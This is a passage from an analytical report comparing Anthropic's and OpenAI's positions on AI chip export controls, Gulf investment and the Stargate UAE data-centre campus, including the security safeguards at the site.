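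That December, in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) asked senators to block sales of the H200, a much stronger Nvidia chip, and to tighten controls on chipmaking tools. He also asked them to restrict remote access to computing power and to American models. Anthropic had already barred companies majority-owned by Chinese entities from using Claude, wherever those companies were based.

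Chhabra told the committee that American chips were about four times as capable as China's best and that American production was probably about a hundred times larger, which implies a ratio of roughly 400 to 1 in total computing power. The 4% estimate for Huawei that Anthropic cited five months later implies a ratio of 25 to 1. The figures cover different years and companies, but a sixteenfold difference is hard to explain that way. China is well behind by either estimate, but smuggled or licensed chips matter much more if the lower ratio is right.

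At Davos in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the plan to sell H200s to China "crazy" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from the same month, he also made a safety argument that was missing from the April submission. He argued that denying autocracies chips would slow them by a few years, and that democracies could use that time to develop powerful AI more carefully without losing their lead. He did not expect the delay to last longer, because China would eventually make its own chips.

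The essay is also where Anthropic came closest to discussing countries like the UAE. Amodei ranked the actors who might use AI to seize or entrench power, placing the CCP first, democracies that are competitive in AI second and "non-democratic countries with large datacenters" third. A government in this last group might seize a data centre and run the models in it for its own ends. Amodei considered this a smaller risk than China because such countries do not develop leading models, and most are less repressive. In a footnote he accepted that data centres controlled by companies from democracies could help those countries compete with China, but advised caution about very large ones where the rule of law is weak. He did not specify a size limit, name any country in this group or call for a ban.

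In its May 2026 paper, *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, Anthropic called for stronger action against smuggling, against Chinese use of foreign data centres and against "distillation attacks", in which Chinese labs use fake accounts to collect an American model's answers and train their own models on them. In Anthropic's scenarios, American models might be 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028 if Washington closed these loopholes. If it didn't, Chinese models would be only a few months behind, and Beijing could spread them cheaply around the world. The paper appeared during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating export controls (The Decoder, *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, 2026).

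Anthropic consistently named China as the main threat. It was less consistent about whether the threat was China in particular or authoritarian government in general:

| Statement | Threat named | Treatment of countries like the Gulf states |
|---|---|---|
| Submission on the diffusion rule, April 2025 | China | More chips for secure countries, with conditions where smuggling is likely |
| Response to the AI Action Plan, July 2025 | China and the CCP | None |
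| Chhabra's testimony, December 2025 | The CCP, with "authoritarian governance" as the underlying concern | None |
| Amodei's essay, January 2026 | Both, with the CCP as the greater danger | Caution about very large data centres |
| *2028* paper, May 2026 | The CCP, and in principle "any powerful authoritarian political systems" | None by name, but stricter controls on Chinese use of foreign data centres |

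Over the same period, Anthropic shifted its emphasis from limiting exports to the rest of the world to promoting them. In April 2025 it defended caps on foreign computing power as a way to get companies to build at home. By December Chhabra was praising the administration's effort to spread the American "stack", which he defined as "American models running on American chips in American data centers". In the *2028* paper, Anthropic no longer mentioned caps and urged the government to promote exports of American AI and lock in "trusted American infrastructure" before China could gain a foothold.

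These positions are compatible if American companies own and control the foreign sites. But the earlier argument counts against a very large data centre in Abu Dhabi, and an administration that wanted to sell the UAE chips for one could easily have cited the *2028* paper in its defence, provided it kept Chinese customers out.

### Jeffrey Ding's charge of dogmatism

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how technologies spread, sharply criticized the *2028* paper. His ChinAI newsletter post, *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026), disputes seven of the paper's assumptions and compares Anthropic to a church whose members never question its beliefs.

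One objection concerns the timetable, although Anthropic's forecast had barely moved. In January 2025 Amodei had predicted transformative AI for 2026 or 2027, and now the date was 2028. But Anthropic's April 2025 submission had already given a range of 18 to 36 months, which ran until the spring of 2028. Ding says people in the field have been telling him since 2017 that it is two years away. Capabilities had advanced quickly, however. Amodei pointed out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that in four years models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

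Ding's argument about adoption is harder to answer. Anthropic claimed that a government could field a new model's military capabilities "in weeks, not years", citing a discussion of weapons development in Ukraine. Ding has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that they took much longer to change economies and armies. Electricity transformed militaries over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than the United States, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

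Export controls may push China to develop its own advanced chips and to reorganise its supply chains so that future controls no longer work. These long-term effects hardly matter if AI changes the balance of power within two years, but if it takes ten, China might have its own chips by the time AI matters most.

A footnote to Amodei's January essay has the best reply to the argument that export controls push China to build its own chip industry. He would oppose chip sales even if powerful AI were much further away, because China is determined to build that industry anyway and American chips would only help China in the meantime. Anthropic's *2028* paper supports this by noting that Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the controls. That shows China had reason to build its own industry without the controls, but they may still have made it try harder.

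Some uses of AI also spread faster than electricity did. Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model than in all of 2025, according to the *2028* paper. Ding sees this as evidence that many of the browser's systems were already well defended. He concedes there is "some validity" to the fear that the Chinese government would get early access to a similar model from a Chinese lab, because Chinese law requires some companies to report software vulnerabilities to the state. A reader replied to Ding's post that he was too dismissive of AI systems speeding up their own development. Ding does consider this, but expects that organisations would still need time to adjust. He gives the example of three OpenAI engineers who built software without writing any code by hand and for a while spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's work.

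Ding also rejects the choice between a world led by democratic AI and one led by authoritarian AI. He notes that American companies already offer Chinese models, and that authoritarian technology does not automatically make its buyers authoritarian. The Gulf poses another problem for Anthropic's scheme, one Ding does not raise. An absolute monarchy that runs American models on American chips strengthens the American side of the competition, but the technology may also strengthen the monarchy's ruler. Anthropic says that in its preferred future, AI would make it harder for authoritarian states to violate people's rights, but it does not explain how this would work when the state is an American partner.

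### Anthropic and the UAE chip agreements

The administration announced its AI agreement with the UAE 16 days after Anthropic filed its submission. Axios reported that people in Washington worried about chips leaking to China and about American companies moving data centres to the Gulf, where subsidies could make the centres much cheaper. Anthropic had just warned about both. It has no known public comment on that agreement, the licences of November 2025 or the much broader easing of July 2026, though it may have commented somewhere less visible or in private.

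Some of Anthropic's statements did not address chip sales to Gulf states, though the subject would have been relevant. In its response to the AI Action Plan, about two months after the Abu Dhabi announcement, Anthropic objected only to sales to China. Chhabra testified within weeks of the government approving tens of thousands of chips for G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain, but did not mention either company.

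Amodei wrote in a 2025 staff memo, which *Wired* published in *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*, that Anthropic had "vociferously pushed for not allowing big data centers in the Middle East". In its public submission, Anthropic had asked for conditions on large data centres in risky countries rather than a ban, so Amodei was either referring to private lobbying or overstating the company's position.

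The July 2026 easing gave the UAE a status that no other Middle Eastern state, including Israel, has, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). The list of companies exempt from licences included OpenAI but not Anthropic. Anthropic continued to campaign for export controls, and on 30 November The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reported that Amodei was pressing Congress to strengthen them.

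## What OpenAI asked the US government to do

OpenAI asked the US government to keep advanced chips from China, but it wanted far fewer limits on other countries than Anthropic did. In March 2025 it proposed keeping the three tiers of the diffusion rule but removing the caps on how much computing power a country could import. Two months later its chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators he was glad the rule was being dropped.

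Altman had set out the reasoning in a July 2024 Washington Post article, *Who will control the future of AI?* He described a choice between a global AI led by the United States and its allies, which would spread the technology's benefits, and an authoritarian one, whose owners would use it to entrench their power, with "no third option". He warned about authoritarian governments in general, and told Axios that the "small 'd' democratic" world had to win (*Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, 2024).

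His proposals were mostly about building and selling AI. The article, also cited as *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one*, asked for better security at AI companies, public-private partnerships to build infrastructure, and a "coherent commercial diplomacy policy for AI". OpenAI gave details of the diplomacy policy eight months later.

### The March 2025 submission

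The White House had asked for suggestions for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI's vice president of global affairs replied on 13 March (Lehane 2025), nearly seven weeks before Anthropic sent the Commerce Department its comment on the diffusion rule. He discussed export controls, state AI laws, copyright, infrastructure and the government's own use of AI, and invoked competition with China on each. He warned, for instance, that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked while American companies lost the right to use copyrighted works. OpenAI had an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion, so its warnings about China deserve somewhat less weight.

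Lehane described the export market for American AI using two terms from sales planning. The "total addressable market" was the whole world except China and its few allies. The "serviceable addressable market" was the countries that would prefer to build AI on "democratic rails", and he argued that Washington should get as many of them as possible to commit to doing so. Export controls would serve partly as a sales tool, because a country could get easier access to American chips by choosing American technology and shutting out Chinese suppliers.

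| | Diffusion rule | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 18 close allies, almost unrestricted | Allies, plus countries that commit to democratic AI principles and pose a low risk of diverting chips |
| Tier 2 | About 150 countries, with caps | Only countries with a history of letting chips or other American technology reach Tier 3 |
| Tier 3 | China, Russia, Iran and others under US arms embargoes | The same countries, with existing controls kept and possibly extended |

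Most Tier 2 countries presumably have no such history, so they could have moved up by making the commitment. Lehane described this as deploying AI "in ways that promote more freedoms for their citizens", following principles that the US government would set out. Under OpenAI's own version of those principles, markets should be free and competitive, developers and users should be free to direct AI tools within common safety standards, and governments should not use AI to amass power, control their citizens or coerce other states. Lehane wanted a transparent process for deciding when a Tier 2 country was ready to move up, but he gave no measure of whether a country was keeping the commitment.

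He also suggested security requirements for data centres in Tier 1 countries:

- no relationships with the military or intelligence services of Tier 3 countries;
- no military or intelligence work at the site for Tier 3 countries or "human rights violators";
- no Chinese-made equipment, such as Huawei's Ascend chips, and no models that violate users' privacy or create security risks;
- corporate control by companies with headquarters in Tier 1 countries;
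- up-to-date protection against hackers, disloyal staff and the theft of model weights.

Read literally, the requirement about human rights violators would stop a data centre in Abu Dhabi from doing intelligence work for the UAE's own government if Washington counted that government as a violator. Lehane didn't explain who would make that judgement, and he said only that the requirements "could include" the items he listed.

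He named no Gulf state, so it is also unclear which tier the UAE would have been in. A country with a clean record on smuggling that declined to make the democratic commitment would not have fitted any of the tiers. If Washington had put the UAE in Tier 2 over fears of diversion, a buyer there could still have received advanced chips if it met the Tier 1 security requirements and added further corporate controls and technical safeguards, such as chip features that make diversion harder. The requirement for Tier 1 ownership would have been a problem for G42, which is based in Abu Dhabi, but not for an American company operating there. BIS later took a similar approach when it pressed G42 to become a US company.

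Lehane listed ending country caps among his measures for Tier 1 countries, and he extended those measures to Tier 2. Under his plan, the US would therefore have controlled who ran a data centre and how securely, but set no fixed limit on its size.

He also wrote that hundreds of billions of dollars in global funds were waiting to be invested in AI infrastructure and would go to projects shaped by the Chinese Communist Party if the United States did not act quickly. This was doubtful for the Gulf's largest investors, because MGX had backed OpenAI five months earlier and G42 had given up its Chinese holdings to get American chips.

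OpenAI wanted strict controls on China itself to continue. Lehane suggested that they could also cover the chips needed for large-scale inference, which means running a trained model to answer users, and for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. He also proposed adding components for making AI chips and data centres, and called for coordinated bans on Huawei chips around the world. His description of inference chips closely fits the H20, which Nvidia could still sell in China at the time. But Lehane did not name the H20, and his suggestion that controls "could" cover such chips was much weaker than the objection Anthropic made that July.

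The two labs also drew different lessons from DeepSeek. Anthropic cited the company's shortage of chips as evidence that controls worked. OpenAI's Lehane treated DeepSeek's R1 model as a sign that the American lead was small and shrinking, though he rated R1 no better than several American models. In May, when a senator asked Altman how important DeepSeek was, he answered "not a huge deal".

### Altman's Senate testimony

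Altman appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025. His written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), promoted OpenAI for Countries, a programme the company had launched the day before, but did not mention export controls. Under the programme, OpenAI would help governments build data centres and local AI industries, and in exchange those governments would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion infrastructure project in the United States.

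Near the end of the hearing, Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, asked the witnesses what should replace the diffusion rule. The rule had not yet been rescinded, but the Commerce Department said that day that President Trump planned to replace it with a simpler one, according to The Boston Globe's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress*. Altman said he "also was glad to see that rescinded", according to the transcript in Lima-Strong (2025), *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*. He accepted that some constraints would be needed but thought the goal should be "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion". The week before, Anthropic had asked the government to keep the rule and tighten it.

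Altman's answer also departed from OpenAI's own submission. Lehane had wanted to repair the three-tier system, while Altman welcomed its removal without asking for a replacement. OpenAI had always disliked the caps, so its position on those was consistent. But the tiers had also given countries a reason to make the democratic commitment, since they could move up by making it. Altman did not propose a new incentive to replace that one.

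Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, gave Cruz a more specific answer. He also wanted to abolish the caps, but would have allowed exports of the most advanced chips only to data centres run by trusted providers. The providers would have had to meet security standards, prevent diversion, keep out the Chinese military and block uses such as designing biological weapons.

Altman made one firm distinction, between training and inference. OpenAI intended to build its "biggest and best data centers" in the United States and to do its training and core research there. It wanted to build inference centres with partners abroad, and was already working with the US government on that. He described this mainly as the company's plan, but added that the most important models should still be created in America.

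Keeping training at home would prevent a host government from controlling the place where a lab develops its next model. The protection is limited, because the same chips can often handle both training and inference, and a lab has to put a model's weights in a data centre to run the model there. Lehane had also pointed out that models now improve when they use more compute during inference, and he had suggested denying China the chips for it. A very large inference centre is therefore valuable to whoever controls it. OpenAI has since begun running models in the UAE for eligible businesses and public bodies. According to tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*, the only other regions where customers can keep this processing local are the United States and Europe.

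More broadly, Altman told senators he wanted "the whole world on the US stack", from chips to applications such as ChatGPT, and compared the benefit to the power America gets from iPhones and Google. He also said that technology from an untrusted supplier might contain back doors or corrupted data. When he stressed the importance of American companies winning with their products, he admitted to "talking my book a little bit", a trader's phrase for recommending what one already owns.

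### Altman's doubts about chip controls

By August 2025 Altman doubted that restricting China's access to chips worked. He met reporters in San Francisco on 14 August, a few weeks after the administration had decided to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again. When one asked whether it would be reassuring if fewer AI chips were reaching China, he replied, "My instinct is that doesn't work," according to CNBC's *OpenAI's Altman warns the U.S. is underestimating China's next-gen AI threat* (2025). He said the government might control the wrong thing, or people might build their own chip factories or find other workarounds. He thought China could probably build inference capacity faster than the United States.

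Buntz (2025), in *Altman warns U.S. AI lead slipping to China as grid strains*, took Altman to mean that tighter export controls alone would not slow Beijing, which is probably a fair reading of an off-the-cuff answer. Altman did not ask the government to lift any controls, and he had said he was worried about China. Still, OpenAI had advised the White House five months earlier to keep those controls and consider extending them.

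His point about factories is strongest over a decade or so, since building a competitive chip industry takes years. Huawei's small output compared with Nvidia's suggests the workarounds had not closed the gap. Amodei also expected China to succeed eventually, but still opposed selling it chips in the meantime.

By then, OpenAI needed to get chips through the export controls. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Oracle Helping Handle Chip Export Controls* (2025) reports that OpenAI's infrastructure chief, Peter Hoeschele, said in October 2025 that Oracle was helping the company expand outside the United States, including by dealing with the rules on chips. He called Oracle a "one-stop-shop for any country". The July 2026 rule exempted OpenAI from needing licences for its own chips in the UAE.

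### What "democratic rails" ask of a host government

When it launched OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI (2025) defined democratic AI as developing, using and deploying AI in a way that "protects and incorporates long-standing democratic principles". Its examples, which included preventing governments from using AI "to amass control", closely matched the three principles in Lehane's submission. Lehane presented the programme as part of a contest between democratic and autocratic AI in Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025), which noted that people disagree widely about what "democratic AI" means.

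Two weeks later the UAE became the programme's first partner. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* described the programme as "rooted in democratic values, open markets, and trusted partnerships". Lehane then discussed the deal in a video interview. Fox Business' headline for the video described the deal as a chance to innovate within "democratic rails" (Fox Business' *Trump enlists OpenAI to help launch first installment of Stargate Project*). The quotation marks suggest the phrase was Lehane's, and he had used it in March.

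In this metaphor, rails are the chips, data centres and models on which a country's other AI services run. Lehane's submission used both "democratic rails" and "American rails", and *Open weights and AI for all*, about models that anyone can download, used "US-led rails". Used this way, the terms describe the supplier, so the UAE can meet that standard simply by buying American technology. OpenAI's definition of democratic AI is more demanding, because it also covers what a government does with the technology after buying it.

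Critics immediately questioned the plan's democratic language. In *The US government has most to gain from ‘OpenAI for countries’*, the Financial Times asked what "democratic rails" could mean in a country that Freedom House scored at 18 out of 100. In *OpenAI’s plan for “democratic AI”* (2025), Sherwood News made the same point about the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and noted that OpenAI expected partner countries to invest in its American data centres.

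OpenAI published security conditions for the programme on 17 May, five days before it announced the UAE deal. It promised to approve everyone with access to its models and systems, to assess the risks of each new model before deploying it in a partner country, and to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. These terms protect the technology but set no requirements for the host country's elections, courts, press or treatment of critics.

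Other OpenAI rules do restrict what a government can do with the company's models. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, contains "red-line principles" that give human rights a very high priority. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to localization*, these principles apply to every deployment, including those under OpenAI for Countries. In a June 2026 statement published by Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) listed mass domestic surveillance and persecution among the harms its models should not facilitate. An Emirati agency would break these rules if it used ChatGPT to track dissidents, but not if it used another company's software on American chips, because the rules cover only OpenAI's own services.

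They also leave room for censorship. In February 2026 OpenAI was discussing a special version of ChatGPT for the UAE with G42, according to Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*. The global version would remain available, but OpenAI planned to adapt it where Emirati law prohibits content and to tell users when that happened. In Semafor's hypothetical example, someone who asks about gay rights is told that the request violates local law. The notice is better than silent censorship, but the user is still not free to "choose how they work with and direct AI", one of OpenAI's own examples of a democratic principle. The Preamble's *The Myth of “Democratic AI”* objected that OpenAI's documents never made clear how far such customization could go. The red lines set limits for grave abuses, but much less clearly for ordinary political speech.

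In WIRED's *'Sovereign AI' Has Become a New Front in the US-China Tech War*, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended working with undemocratic governments. He argued that such partnerships can help these governments become more liberal, and called this a bet that "engagement is better than containment". Kwon would provide the technology first and hope that greater freedom followed, whereas Lehane's plan would have required a country to commit to democratic principles before it joined the top tier.

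In its principles for national security work, OpenAI acknowledged that some important partners "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework", but also wrote that being an American ally or partner "is not enough on its own". It expects work with the United States and its allies to satisfy OpenAI's own limits and safeguards. So a host government has to respect rules on security and use, but does not have to be a democracy.

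### How the two labs compare

OpenAI and Anthropic both officially wanted to keep advanced chips from China, and differed mainly over third countries. Anthropic wanted to limit how many chips those countries could get, with exceptions that depended on preventing smuggling and Chinese access. OpenAI wanted no such limits, but in March 2025 it proposed a political condition that Anthropic's submission did not include.

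| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips to China | Opposed sales of the H20 and H200 and asked for tighter controls | Asked to keep controls and perhaps extend them (March 2025); Altman doubted that they worked (August 2025) |
| Chips to the Gulf | More for secure countries, with strict conditions on large sites where smuggling was likely; Amodei later urged caution about very large data centres where the rule of law is weak | No country caps; security requirements and, for Tier 1, a commitment to democratic AI principles |
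| Diffusion rule | Keep it and make it stricter | Keep the tiers without the caps (March 2025); glad to see it go (May 2025) |
| Training frontier models abroad | Warned against depending on foreign data centres | Train in the United States and run models abroad with partners |

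## OpenAI's money and computing deals in the Gulf

MGX has financed OpenAI by buying its shares and by investing in Stargate, the venture that builds data centres for it in the United States. MGX helped fund OpenAI's $6.6 billion round in October 2024. In March 2026 it co-led a $122 billion round, its fifth follow-on investment in the company, according to Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (2026). Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and about two dozen others also took part, so MGX may not have supplied most of the money. The size of its stake does not appear to be public.

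OpenAI went back to Gulf investors that autumn. In September it planned to raise up to $30 billion at a valuation of as much as $1.5 trillion, and by early October it was in talks with MGX, other Emirati funds and the American asset manager BlackRock, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (2026). A month later it had cut the target by at least a third and the valuation to $1.25 trillion. A group of UAE investors including MGX had promised billions of dollars and would probably be the largest backer, according to TMTPost's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方，软银和Coatue拟各投资数亿美元*, a Chinese news brief relaying an unnamed outlet's report. SoftBank and the investment firm Coatue were each discussing investing several hundred million dollars.

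Investors transferred the first $11 billion on 6 November, and OpenAI hoped to raise up to $9 billion more in the following weeks, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). The report's sources did not identify the investors, so how much of the money came from Abu Dhabi is unconfirmed.

Shares at this price bring little formal influence, since even the entire $11 billion would have bought the Emirati group less than 1% of OpenAI. The group's bargaining power comes more from OpenAI's need for cash. OpenAI had over $665 billion in chip and data-centre commitments in July, and the smaller round suggests that investors did not want to put in $30 billion at the price it first asked. OpenAI therefore has good reason to keep a large and willing investor happy, at least until its planned stock market listing in 2027.

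MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Spreading money this way would make sense for an investor that wanted a share of the industry's profits, or for a state that wanted good relations with whichever lab ends up with the best models.

SoftBank and OpenAI lead the American Stargate venture, with Oracle and MGX as partners, according to Middle East AI News' *Tech leaders unite to build Stargate UAE AI hub*. The UAE promised more money for American data centres in its May 2025 agreement with Washington. David Sacks of the White House said the UAE would fund infrastructure in the United States "at least as large and powerful" as its own, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. When OpenAI announced Stargate UAE a week later, it said Emirati investment in the American Stargate was the other half of the deal, but gave no amount.

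The Abu Dhabi cluster is to cost $30 billion, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. At that price, matching it in the United States would cost another $30 billion, and matching the whole campus would cost about $150 billion. Not all of that money would go to OpenAI's own projects, but OpenAI stood to gain computing capacity in both countries.

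### How Stargate UAE works

Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of a planned 5-gigawatt campus, which officials originally wanted to build on 10 square miles (26 square kilometres) of Abu Dhabi. OpenAI is its main customer. According to the partners' launch statement, *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025), they divided the work as follows:

| Part of the project | Who is responsible | Not stated at the launch |
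|---|---|---|
| Land | Abu Dhabi hosts the campus | Who owns the site, and on what terms G42 may use it |
| Buildings | G42 builds them | Whether G42 will own all of them |
| Chips | Nvidia supplies its GB300 systems | Which partner owns them |
| Networks and their security | Cisco | |
| Daily operation | OpenAI and Oracle | How they share the work |
| Electricity | Nuclear, solar and gas power | Price and length of the supply contract |

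SoftBank is also a partner, though the statement does not specify its role.

The most important gap concerns who owns the chips, because an owner can usually decide to move them, sell them or let others use them. Sacks said American cloud companies would own and operate "the vast majority of the compute" under the UAE agreement, but G42 wanted to own some chips itself. In October 2025, after the administration had reportedly left G42 out of early exports, a spokesperson insisted that the company could safely house and own the most advanced chips, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025).

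The next month, the Commerce Department approved 35,000 GB300s for G42, enough to fill about a third of the cluster's first 200-megawatt stage. Since July 2026, G42, OpenAI and Oracle have all been able to import chips without a licence, so the cluster may well end up with several owners.

Only large American cloud companies and other approved providers may run services on the campus, but Emirati ministries and companies can buy those services. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the cluster would let every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE connect its data to the most advanced models. OpenAI also wants to serve customers outside the UAE, and said the site could reach people within a 2,000-mile radius, up to half the world's population.

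The other four gigawatts are for other tenants, which Emirati officials were still seeking when they launched the project. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). Stargate UAE alone would therefore need about 5% of that demand.

The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, enough for roughly 100,000 chips, were due in 2026. In June the developers expected to open the first phase before the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026), and the date had not changed in September. OpenAI already runs models on chips in Emirati data centres for local customers. But its November agreements with Abu Dhabi do not show that Stargate UAE has opened, because they refer only to "UAE data centres" and OpenAI could have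 rented space in an older one.

### The November 2026 agreements

On 2 November 2026 Altman met Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, the crown prince of Abu Dhabi, who then watched OpenAI sign four agreements with Emirati institutions. Most of what is known about them comes from official statements, such as the state news agency's report, published by Gulf News as *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026).

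| Emirati partner | What OpenAI's models will do |
|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi government | Help officials check applications for permits and certificates against regulations |
| Mubadala, with G42's subsidiary Inception42 | Analyse investments, look for opportunities and assess risks |
| ADNOC, the state oil company, with Inception42 | Support operating, investment and commercial decisions |
| Inception42 | Spread the use of AI in government, business and education over five years |

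The agreement with the government has progressed furthest. Staff translate policies and regulations into machine-readable form, and a model checks each application against them. Each assessment cites the rule it relies on, and an official makes the final decision. A pilot on food imports is already running at the emirate's agriculture and food safety authority, using chips inside the UAE.

Checking food imports is a sensible place to start, because the rules are fairly clear and mistakes are often easy to correct. Citing a rule also gives a rejected importer something to challenge. But the method works equally well for rules that restrict speech or association, and the statement doesn't specify which permits will come next. Officials who handle hundreds of recommendations a day may also approve them without much thought, which would effectively leave the decisions to the model.

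ADNOC's agreement is the larger commercial deal. The company described itself as the first in the energy sector to use OpenAI Frontier, a platform for coordinating AI agents across a business, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026). These agents will also run on chips in the UAE, so ADNOC's data can stay in the country while a model processes it. This appeals to a state company with commercial secrets, but it requires OpenAI to place the models, including their weights, in the UAE.

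The Inception42 agreement makes G42 a sales partner as well as a builder. OpenAI and Inception42 will work together for large Emirati organisations, with OpenAI supplying models and engineers and Inception42 supplying consultants and its own AI products. Stanciuc reports in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (2026) that these organisations include schools as well as businesses. OpenAI's access to the Emirati market will therefore depend partly on a company chaired by the country's national security adviser.

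OpenAI signed the agreements four days before it received the first $11 billion of its new round. Regional funds were discussing the financing at the time, according to Lee's *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (2026). Mubadala, one of OpenAI's new customers, is also a founder of MGX. OpenAI was asking Abu Dhabi for money while selling it services, so refusing a request from the government would have been awkward, though the timing doesn't prove that one deal was a condition of the other.

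### Safeguards at the site

The US government, G42 and OpenAI all have rules meant to keep the site's chips and models away from China and other forbidden users. The American rules are the hardest to examine. The US government never published the security conditions for G42's 2025 approval, though these matter less now that G42 can import without a licence. In May 2025 the Commerce Department also announced, without giving details, that the UAE would take "stringent measures" against diversion and that the two governments would strengthen "know-your-customer" checks, which verify who customers are before they can rent chips.

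According to Semafor's 2024 report *How the UAE got the US to bless its AI ambitions*, G42 screened customers, workers and visitors, and did not let Chinese nationals work at its data centres. It monitored activity in real time, because an unusual rise in computing might mean that a customer was training a model large enough to worry national security officials. It had also hired US Defense Department contractors to try to break in. These are serious measures, although outsiders would need the results of the break-in tests to judge how well they work. The operator can also learn a good deal about what its customers are doing from this monitoring.

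OpenAI's general security conditions for foreign partnerships are public. The company added no others in its launch announcement for the Abu Dhabi site, though it may have agreed on more detailed ones with its partners.

The fullest public defence of the arrangement is Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi's *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (2025), from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip and data-centre industries. They call the fear that chips will be shipped on to China "overplayed", because American companies or firms closely linked to them would operate most of the hardware. Sacks went further and said an inspector could simply visit a data centre and count the server racks.

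Inspections are a reasonable answer to smuggling. Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72, and a full gigawatt of them would fill roughly 7,000 racks, so an inspector would notice if many were missing. Inspections also work better than software that reports a chip's location. Patel and colleagues warn that someone with physical access could easily fool such software.

Counting racks does not prevent remote use, however. A Chinese customer could rent the chips through a front company without any of them leaving Abu Dhabi. Patel and colleagues recommend strict customer checks but note that these can fail, as when TSMC made most of the processors for Huawei's Ascend chips on orders from Sophgo, which they describe as a shell company. The risk should be fairly small while OpenAI uses the chips for its own services, and larger in parts of the campus where cloud companies rent computing power to many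 customers.

A thief might also want the model itself. Training it can cost billions of dollars, but its weights take up only a few terabytes. At one gigabit per second, someone could copy two terabytes in about four and a half hours. If the operator limited outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to ten megabits per second, copying them would take over eighteen days, giving monitoring software much longer to detect the theft. Patel and colleagues recommend such limits, along with protected hardware, defences against hackers, surprise inspections and background checks on staff. The protection depends on having all of these measures because each can fail.

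Matthew Eitel of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) was much less confident that such rules would be enforced. In a critique after President Trump's 2025 tour of the Gulf, he called BIS, the agency responsible for export controls, understaffed, underfunded and poorly equipped, and noted that details of the new agreements remained sparse. His point about enforcement matters more since July 2026, when BIS stopped reviewing G42's chip imports case by case.

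American intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 had allegedly given Huawei technology that the Chinese military later used to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE* (2025). Samuel Hammond, who wrote the post after visiting the country, supports chip controls on China but judged that opinion in Washington had shifted in favour of working with G42. The alleged transfer gives critics a specific reason for concern, but it came before G42 gave up its Chinese holdings. It is therefore better evidence of what the company was willing to do then than of what it would do now, when it has far more American business to lose.

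Hammond disclosed that the Middle East Institute organised his trip and the UAE's embassy sponsored it. The institute also published Mohammed Soliman's favourable assessments of the Gulf as a place for data centres. Both men could still be right, but an embassy-sponsored tour is a weak test of security because hosts can choose what visitors see.

Some critics would accept Gulf sites on stricter terms. In a Senate Banking Committee (2025) letter, Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration to keep most of the computing power for training frontier models in the United States and impose strong security rules on foreign data centres. They feared that subsidies would draw the industry abroad and, like Anthropic, cited semiconductors, solar panels and batteries as precedents.

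The senators wanted two requirements in the diffusion rule's replacement, which BIS had still not issued a year later. OpenAI's plan to train models in the United States and run them in Abu Dhabi is compatible with the first. It is difficult to tell whether the Abu Dhabi site meets the second because so few of the security terms are public.

ChinaTalk's *About That AI Middle East Deal* takes a similar position, although its author does not consider the Gulf states reliable allies. The post argues that the Middle East could host many data centres, serving local users and earning money for investors, if safeguards prevented the diversion of the chips or their computing power. It treats location as less important than who really controls the hardware, which depends partly on the host government.

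### What the UAE government could do

Rules against theft and smuggling work best when the host government helps enforce them. The UAE has strong reasons to help because it relies on American chips and weapons and has invested heavily in the United States. But its interests could change during the life of the site, and it has several ways to pressure OpenAI.

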